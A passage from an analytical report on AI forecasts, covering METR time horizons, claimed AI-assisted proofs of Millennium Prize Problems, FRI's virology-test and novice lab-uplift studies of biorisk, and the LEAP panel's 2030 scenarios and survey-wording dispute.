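Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. If METR's testers really are ten times slower than people who know the project, accounting for that would cut the 33-fold difference at OpenAI to about threefold, which messier tasks and other factors would have to explain. Naam rightly objects that even a tenfold allowance isn't enough, but it would leave much less to explain.

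The 16-minute figure is also fragile when we derive it this way, because the success rates behind it are for tasks of two to eight hours. We have to assume the curve keeps its shape over the three doublings between 16 minutes and two hours. Faults that affect tasks of every length, such as a broken tool or a vague request, flatten the curve and sharply lower the 80% point. The success rate on long tasks is a more direct measure. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose by about 0.18 a month in log-odds, and at that rate it would reach 80% around September 2027. It could level off before then if a fifth or more of the requests are impossible as written. Researchers may also change what they ask for as the agents improve, which could raise or lower the rate.

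Tests by other organisations point to similar limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The two models in the title have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. However, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons would suggest, probably because each project had an unusually well-specified goal.

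## AI help in solving a Millennium Prize Problem

LEAP also asked about work that, unlike writing browsers and compilers, nobody had managed to do. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published what it says is a solution to one of these problems, and mathematicians generally believe it is correct. The forecast hasn't been resolved because it depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which won't consider a solution until at least two years after publication.

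### The problems and the panel's forecasts

The institute, a US foundation, chose seven famous open questions in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) lists them as the Riemann hypothesis (about prime numbers), P versus NP (about computing), the Navier–Stokes problem (about moving fluids), the Yang–Mills problem (about elementary particles), the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture (about the solutions of equations), and the Poincaré and Hodge conjectures (about shapes). The institute has accepted a solution only to the Poincaré conjecture, so six remain officially unsolved.

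The experts disagreed widely about 2030. A quarter of them gave a probability of 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

Good arguments supported a high probability. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. AI needed to help solve only one of the six, and its help could count even if a person had the main idea. But mathematicians had produced only one accepted solution in 25 years. One mathematician on the panel had doubted AI's creativity when forecasting FrontierMath scores, and those doubts apply even more strongly here. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait.

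That wait makes the panel's 10% forecast for 2027 puzzling, because few panelists can have thought a proof was that likely to be in print within months. Many had probably either not looked up the rule or assumed FRI would not require formal acceptance, and so were forecasting when a convincing proof would appear. If so, their 20% for 2030 is also a forecast of a convincing proof, and the event they had in mind has probably already happened.

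### What OpenAI's proof asserts

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u = f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a blowup or singularity. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

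OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a blowup can happen. In its example, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster, until the speed at its centre grows without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

The problem is hard because the force must be smooth. Anyone can choose a flow that becomes infinitely fast, put it into the left side of the equation and calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force would also become infinite, which proves nothing about fluids. In OpenAI's example, the terms on the left side become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth.

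The result matches the official problem. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the institute's description of it, which lists four proofs that could each win the prize, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Two would show that smooth flows last forever, and the other two would show that they can break down. The breakdown proofs allow an outside force, and OpenAI claims to have produced both. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

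OpenAI's proof doesn't address what a fluid does when no outside force acts on it, which many people would find the more natural question. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. They had worked with AI on related equations before. A force of zero counts as smooth, so their result would satisfy a breakdown route by itself. But they haven't released a file of numerical data that a key step needs, so nobody else can fully check the proof yet.

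### How much of the work AI did

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on every open one, using an unreleased model. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

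People helped by telling some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a blowup, and by using another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that the paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

The proof also builds on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid whom Fefferman calls the heroes of the story. They had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows, which they call layers, so that the combination blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough for the prize. The agents seem to have found a way to make it smooth enough.

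None of this is likely to matter for the forecast, which requires only substantial assistance from AI. A dispute over credit is also unlikely to matter. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on work that he and Alpöge did with its products, and OpenAI denies that it did. Both teams used AI heavily, so the answer could affect who gets the prize money but would hardly change the conclusion that AI helped.

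### What others have checked

OpenAI published the proof as a 166-page paper and as a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the statement at the top of the Lean file is the problem that mathematicians care about, because the software can't.

A study in October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a different one. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

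This is probably not fatal, but it weakens the case for the paper. The main reason for confidence in OpenAI's result is the Lean check, and if the proofs differ, the check supports only the one in the code. A journal's referees would then have to verify the paper's argument by reading it, which is difficult. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying the paper "is not written for humans" and reports his view that it would need serious rewriting before it could advance the field. In late November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* still said the proof appears correct but mathematicians haven't fully vetted it.

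Most of OpenAI's other mathematical results have had less attention. In October 2026, it released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of shapes. Even if the proof is correct, it won't count toward LEAP's question, because the prize is for the general conjecture.

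### The Riemann hypothesis and half of Yang–Mills

On the day the unforced Navier–Stokes paper came out, Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no full written argument.

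The checking went much faster than for Navier–Stokes. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematics library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools had compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's own version of the hypothesis, and that separate programs had checked the proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain the proof was right, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

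But nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof. He chose the general approach, then Claude "far outpaced" him, and he warned that his summary of some parts might make no sense. AI's contribution is unusually clear here because Alpöge could hardly have worked out alone key steps that he can't yet explain.

OpenAI also claims to have solved part of the Yang–Mills problem. The first half of the problem is to prove that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound, and the second, called the mass gap, is to prove that it predicts no massless particles. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the company's proof of the first half, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The members checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written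 proof, which OpenAI hasn't released. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off".

### Why the forecast may stay open for years

FRI needs credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute to resolve the question as yes. If AI assisted with a solution rather than finding it, a majority of five specialists must also judge that the assistance was substantial. The specialists would probably find that easy to judge for either proof, but getting the institute's reports is the bigger obstacle.

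Under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or a similar publication, stand for at least two years after publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute asks a committee of experts to examine it only after that. It doesn't take submissions directly, so OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize needn't prevent an award, but someone still has to publish a proof. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, put his work online and never sent it to a journal, and other mathematicians published detailed accounts of it. More than seven years passed between his first posting and the prize. At that pace, the institute would decide on OpenAI's proof in late 2033 or later.

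For the question to resolve yes by the end of 2030, a proof must be published by the end of 2028. That leaves about two years to turn a nearly unreadable 166-page paper, or 17 million lines of code, into a proof that referees will accept.

Lean could speed up the later stages, because mathematicians no longer have to spend years looking for a hidden mistake. But the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, says that the rules concern "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" as well as correctness, and it defends the slow pace of evaluation. The institute calls the Riemann announcement historic but announces no award for either problem. Martin Bridson, its president, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge will get the prize. A change in the rules could bring the date forward or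 push it back.

FRI might not need to wait for a prize. On 10 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". The case for treating this as a credible report is weak, because the institute wrote "apparently" and was still referring to "claims" in December. But if it dropped the qualification in 2029, say, without having made an award, FRI would have to decide whether to wait for one.

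The 2040 forecast is easier to judge, and the panel's 60% now looks low. The institute has 14 years to recognise one of at least two apparently correct proofs. The answer would be no only if the proofs failed, nobody got one published and accepted, or the institute refused to recognise such work.

### One event compared with a benchmark score

Unlike a FrontierMath score, the Millennium question gives no credit for partial progress, so solving half of Yang–Mills does not count. Failed attempts are also harder to see, because companies can try the Millennium problems privately and announce only their successes, while a benchmark score includes every problem that a model got wrong. OpenAI did say that it had tried all the open problems, but it moved agents away from the others too early for their failures to show much about what the agents could solve.

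A single yes-or-no result is also weak evidence about a probability, so a yes by 2030 wouldn't prove the median expert wrong. It would be more useful for comparing experts, because a yes is five times as likely if the expert who said 50% was right as it is if the one who said 10% was. A no is only 1.8 times as likely (90% against 50%) if the expert who said 10% was right, and it would be poor evidence even of that if only a committee's decision was missing in 2030.

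The proofs are better evidence of AI's ability than the formal answer will be. Models from two companies produced them within eleven weeks of each other, on problems from different branches of mathematics, so the results are unlikely to come from one model happening to suit one problem.

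## Virology troubleshooting and the forecast risk of epidemics

Unlike most forecasts of AI progress, a study that FRI published in July 2025 also estimated what would follow if a capability arrived early. Most of its participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. The median expert thought that if AI did so by early 2026, the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 matched the team in April 2025. However, when researchers gave beginners o3 and similar models in a real laboratory, they were no more likely to finish the work than beginners without them, which is good reason to doubt that the risk has risen fivefold.

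### The test and the threshold

SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them, something people usually learn in the laboratory rather than from textbooks. Three dozen leading experts answered parts of the test and scored 22% on average. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties.

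FRI required AI to match the best of five teams of virologists, which is harder than beating a typical expert. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, explains that the researchers measured the human teams only after seeing the forecasts. Participants therefore probably had to guess both how fast AI would improve and how well the virologists would do, and some of their error may come from overestimating the virologists.

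More recent models score 55% to 61%, which Hindustan Times describes as on a par with teams of top virologists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the Beam model among the highest scorers, but based only on the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the version it describes.

### The forecast risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes its participants as 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any assumptions and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. The table gives some of the median expert's estimates.

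| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test by early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The second and third figures look reversed, because a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza ought to be more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a written test. Participants may have taken AI passing the test early as a sign that it would be far more capable by 2028, or the difference may be noise in the answers of 46 people. Either way, the 1.5% is a rough estimate.

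The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous answers, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about nine tenths of the increase, but they made that estimate for the influenza scenario, so it may not apply equally to the virology test.

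*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of attack planning. This estimate is similar in size to the previous one, but its condition is based on what people can do with AI, which is closer to the actual danger than AI's score on a test.

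### What a conditional forecast means

A conditional forecast has the form "if X happens by date D, the risk is R". Here X is AI matching the virologists, D is early 2026 and R is 1.5%. The unconditional forecast already includes some chance of X. If E is the epidemic, then

P(E) = P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X).

With P(E) at 0.3% and P(E | X) at 1.5%, P(X) can't be more than 20%, even if there were no risk at all without X. A forecaster who thought X had a 5% chance would put the risk without it at 0.24%. (Group medians don't have to fit the equation exactly, but these are consistent with most participants expecting X after 2030.)

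X has happened, but that doesn't necessarily mean the forecast should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. The increase would be right for an expert who had learned that AI had matched the virologists and nothing else that affects the risk. The test score does no harm by itself. Experts gave the higher forecast because they took the score as evidence that AI could really help people make dangerous viruses, and it may be weak evidence.

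Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the yearly risk of an epidemic is 2% if AI gives beginners real help in the laboratory and 0.25% if it doesn't. If an expert thinks that passing the test would make real help 70% likely, their forecast conditional on a pass should be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.25%, or about 1.5%. If later evidence lowers the chance of real help to 20%, the risk falls to 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 0.6%, even though AI has passed the test. The original forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because it was made without that evidence.

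The outcome by the end of 2028 probably won't show which estimate was better. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so it would be little evidence for either.

### The trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no technical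 instruction, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

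Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

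The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely. If AI had made people five times as likely to finish the core tasks, about 25 of the 77 would have done so instead of four. But the trial can't exclude a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval also includes a slight negative effect of AI on success.

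Small advantages could compound over a long project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a person would be about 2.7 times (1.4³) as likely to complete all three. The trial doesn't show this happening, since the estimated improvement for the three core tasks in the researchers' combined model is only 1.3 times, and that estimate is also uncertain.

The trial also left out parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. They did not study trained biologists or teams, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

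### Why the test and the trial disagree

Experts wrote the questions on the virology test and describe each problem in the right technical terms. A beginner must first notice that something has gone wrong, then describe it, and then judge whether the model's answer makes sense. In a study by Scale AI's research division, beginners with AI scored 28% on the test, according to Hindustan Times. That is better than the average expert but about half of what the latest models score alone. The gap is some evidence that these extra steps matter, although part of it may come from differences between the models.

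Many participants in the trial may also have used AI poorly. They had only four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

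The models were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that frequent bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held the participants back.

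This makes it risky to apply the trial's result to newer models. Better answers would do little to make up for poor manual skill, but developers can fix bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues show that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. It is still unknown whether better advice would get more beginners through all three tasks, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

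Such trials are slow. One of the researchers writes in the post for METR that this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. The post recommends a new trial every six months.

### How forecasters responded to the trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a second FRI study. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

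| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters in the first study underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but this group overestimated its effect in the laboratory. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI's scores and still overestimate its practical effects.

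The second study is also a rough check on the 1.5% forecast. The forecasters answered after Active Site approached FRI in August 2025, at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists. If they had accepted the earlier experts' reasoning, their estimates of the risk in 2028 should have been near 1.5%. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the first study's baseline. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were a different mix and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some may not have known about o3's score, and others may have expected safeguards to work. Still, people seem to have been less alarmed when AI reached the threshold than when they were asked to imagine it.

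After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine that the trial was repeated with newer models, and that 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, less than half of what the first study's experts had forecast for a good score on a written test.

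The forecasters don't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If AI's practical help improves even roughly as fast as its test scores have, those forecasts will be too low.

### How developers classify their models

AI developers acted before the trial's results were available. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Scores on the virology test influenced these decisions.

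"Could no longer rule out" is a much weaker claim than "have shown". As the METR post explains, companies used to rely on biology tests to show that a model was safe, since a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to be much help. Once models outscored experts, the tests could no longer show this, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Treating such a model as potentially dangerous is a reasonable precaution, and it remains so after the trial, which couldn't rule out a doubling of beginners' success.

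These precautions only partly meet the conditions under which the experts expected the risk to return almost to its baseline. The US government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline listed by Homeland Security News Wire, but the experts assumed mandatory screening in all major economies. The Forecasting Research Institute says the safeguards also include a requirement that the leading models stay closed, since a company can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded. If open-weight models are about eight months behind closed ones in virology, as they seem to be in general, they reached o3's level around the end of 2025.

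## Descriptions of what AI will be able to do by 2030

Some forecasts for 2030 describe AI's abilities in words instead of scores. In summer 2025, FRI gave LEAP panelists slow, moderate and rapid descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and asked how a panel would choose among them in December 2030. By late 2026, AI had gone well past the slow description in mathematics and had probably reached it in software, but household robots arguably hadn't reached it. The LEAP panelists' answers need careful reading because FRI first reported them as the chance of each scenario, which is not what it had asked.

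### The three scenarios

The table shortens the descriptions that Murphy and colleagues print in full.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes quick but incremental advances | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Handles about half of 8-hour jobs | Handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No freelancer can do better |
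| Customer service | Resolves most complaints alongside a human team | Can replace nearly all of the team | No human agent can do better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | 100,000-word novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Music | A 3-minute song as good as a major label's | A 5-minute song as good as the labels' best | An album as good as a Grammy winner |
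| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Cars go anywhere a human driver can | They also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people and without help | Do more chores, including plumbing repairs, in any home in the world |

An ability counts only if an AI system can do the task at a reasonable cost and reliably enough. The computing may cost no more than the salary of a suitable professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". The reliability required depends on the context, but it is usually at least that of people who do the task for a living. The ability doesn't have to be in use, so a law that kept driverless cars off the road wouldn't change whether driving counts.

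The cost test is hard to apply to work that people can't do at all. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and the computing cost an estimated several million dollars. A mathematician on $100,000 a year earns about $4,400 in 88 working hours, so on a literal reading the proof fails the test by a factor of several hundred or more. But no mathematician could have solved the problem in 88 hours, and the computing may have been cheap compared with the salaries of everyone who has worked on it since 2000.

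The test also covers only the cost of computing, so a robot with a very expensive body could still pass. The reliability test conflicts with the slow scenario, which describes robots that may be slower than people and need occasional help.

### What the panel expected

The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Superforecasters expected 14% to choose "rapid", and the public expected 26%. This is one of the few cases where the public expected faster progress than the experts.

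The experts disagreed a lot. A quarter of them expected at most 10% of the panel to choose "rapid", while one in ten expected at least 50%. A few high answers can pull an average up, so the typical expert may well have given a figure below the average of 23%.

Panelists who expected rapid progress typically pointed to how consistently AI had improved so far. One cited METR's time horizons, which would reach weeks or months of work by the late 2020s if they kept growing. Another panelist used the same trend to argue for moderate progress, saying that software tasks of that length mostly fit the moderate description. Those who expected slow progress thought that language models would need a "massive paradigm shift" to do better, or that energy shortages would hold AI back.

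People on all sides doubted that robots would keep up. One roboticist pointed to practical problems with sensors and communication delays that would remain "regardless of how good the brain is". Another panelist noted that driverless taxis were still expanding city by city after more than 15 years of research and over $100 billion of investment.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

When FRI published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. But FRI had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025), Bouchard objected to reporting this percentage as a probability and compared it to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

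titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up the objection and found that FRI had mixed up three quantities. The main text of the report gave the chance that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the chance that panelists will choose "rapid". The survey itself asked what share of the panel will choose it.

A little algebra shows how far apart the first and last of these can be. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, h the share of the panel that the expert thinks would choose "rapid" if it happened, and l the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share that the expert should expect is

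s = p × h + (1 − p) × l,

so the probability behind an answer is p = (s − l) / (h − l). Suppose that an expert answers 23% and thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress. If the expert expects nobody to choose "rapid" by mistake, the probability behind the answer is 26%. If the expert expects 5% to do so, it is 21%, and if 20%, only 4%.

The best answer also depends on how FRI scores it. In an example from titotal, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects most of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and about a fifth to choose it otherwise. FRI's penalty grows with the square of the error, so the expert should answer about 35%, the average of the two results weighted by their likelihood. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error, the best answer would be about 20%, because the low result is more likely than not.

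Few panelists can have done this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what FRI was asking. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread the question. titotal argues that if FRI could confuse the three quantities in its own report, many respondents probably did too.

FRI corrected the report and its announcement of the panel. In the new wording, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say the world most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. But the earlier version had already spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as what experts "gave" the technology leaders' timeline.

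FRI asked forecasters how the panel would vote because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Nobody could then score a plain probability, but FRI could still count votes. Ezra Karger of FRI also argued that the format separates a forecaster's own opinion from the group's. Someone who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. But titotal points out that readers can't tell from one number whether a forecaster doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts the panel's judgement. titotal would ask for the probability of each scenario, and then ask separately how the panel will vote.

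A later survey provides a rough check on how much the confusion mattered. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used nearly identical scenarios but asked for probabilities, and collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. The superforecasters' figure for "moderate" is 100% minus their figures for the other two scenarios.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
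|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The superforecasters' 12.6% for "rapid" is close to the 14% from LEAP, so the wording seems to have made little difference to their answer. They may have treated the LEAP question as one about probability, or expected few mistaken votes. The wording may have mattered more for the public, whose answer was 26% in LEAP and 18.1% here, although the two surveys used different samples. The LEAP experts' 23% has no direct counterpart in the table because economists were only one of the four groups on that panel.

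Even these are not quite probabilities of rapid progress, because Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, and the panel could be wrong. titotal calculates that someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 10% chance of misjudging it in either direction, should answer 28%.

### Whether the slow scenario is too ambitious

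Bouchard mainly objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes robots that load dishwashers and AI that completes half of all day-long programming jobs, and no scenario describes a world in which AI barely improves. If panelists took "slow" to mean the least possible progress, the wording may have raised their expectations.

Bouchard supports this with other forecasts about robots. In late 2025, Metaculus users expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, and Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst who has a record of optimism about robotics, expected one around 2035. Bouchard put the chance that AI would have the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000.

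One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario in 2025. Another reader called the view that AI had already reached it "crazy", given the scenario's description of programming jobs and songs.

These positions can be consistent, because a long description can be unlikely as a whole even if every part of it is likely. If a scenario lists ten abilities, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The real figure would be higher, because faster progress in AI would help with many of the abilities at once. A panelist could reasonably think that the full slow scenario won't come true by 2030 and still choose it as the closest of the three.

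But one in 1,000 was much too low for most of the list. AI has since progressed in programming and mathematics, leaving robots as the main item that could keep the slow scenario from fully coming true. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is closer to the view of the people who thought "slow" had already arrived. It says that AI systems already work with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain fields.

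It is harder to tell whether the descriptions biased the answers. Bouchard cites an earlier FRI survey that asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The FRI author considers this a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities. To find out whether the LEAP scenarios had a similar effect, FRI would need to give some panelists a different set, for example one that starts with stagnation.

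### Single tasks in the AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about individual tasks rather than bundles of abilities. The researchers saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to do each of the following without help: build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a large language model (train it further for a particular purpose).

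AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. By that standard, the payment website and the fine-tuning are probably feasible already. AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which are harder to build than a payment site, although a fault in a payment site could cost customers money. Whether the song is feasible is still open to dispute, because "indistinguishable" depends on who is listening and how closely.

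The 2016 survey included tasks that researchers expected to take much longer. The table shows some of the survey's median predicted dates, and the last column gives a judgement of each task's current status.

| Task | Median date | Late 2026 (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2021–22 | Doubtful |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Done |
| Create a top-forty song | 2026 | In dispute |
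| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | Not shown |
| Win the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | Probably feasible |
| Think up and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | Partly done |

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry more than 40 years before AI could produce theorems for the best journals, but the theorems seem to have come first. The theorem task is marked "partly done" because it also requires AI to choose what to prove, and people chose the famous problems that AI has solved. The Putnam judgement is inferred from AI systems' perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

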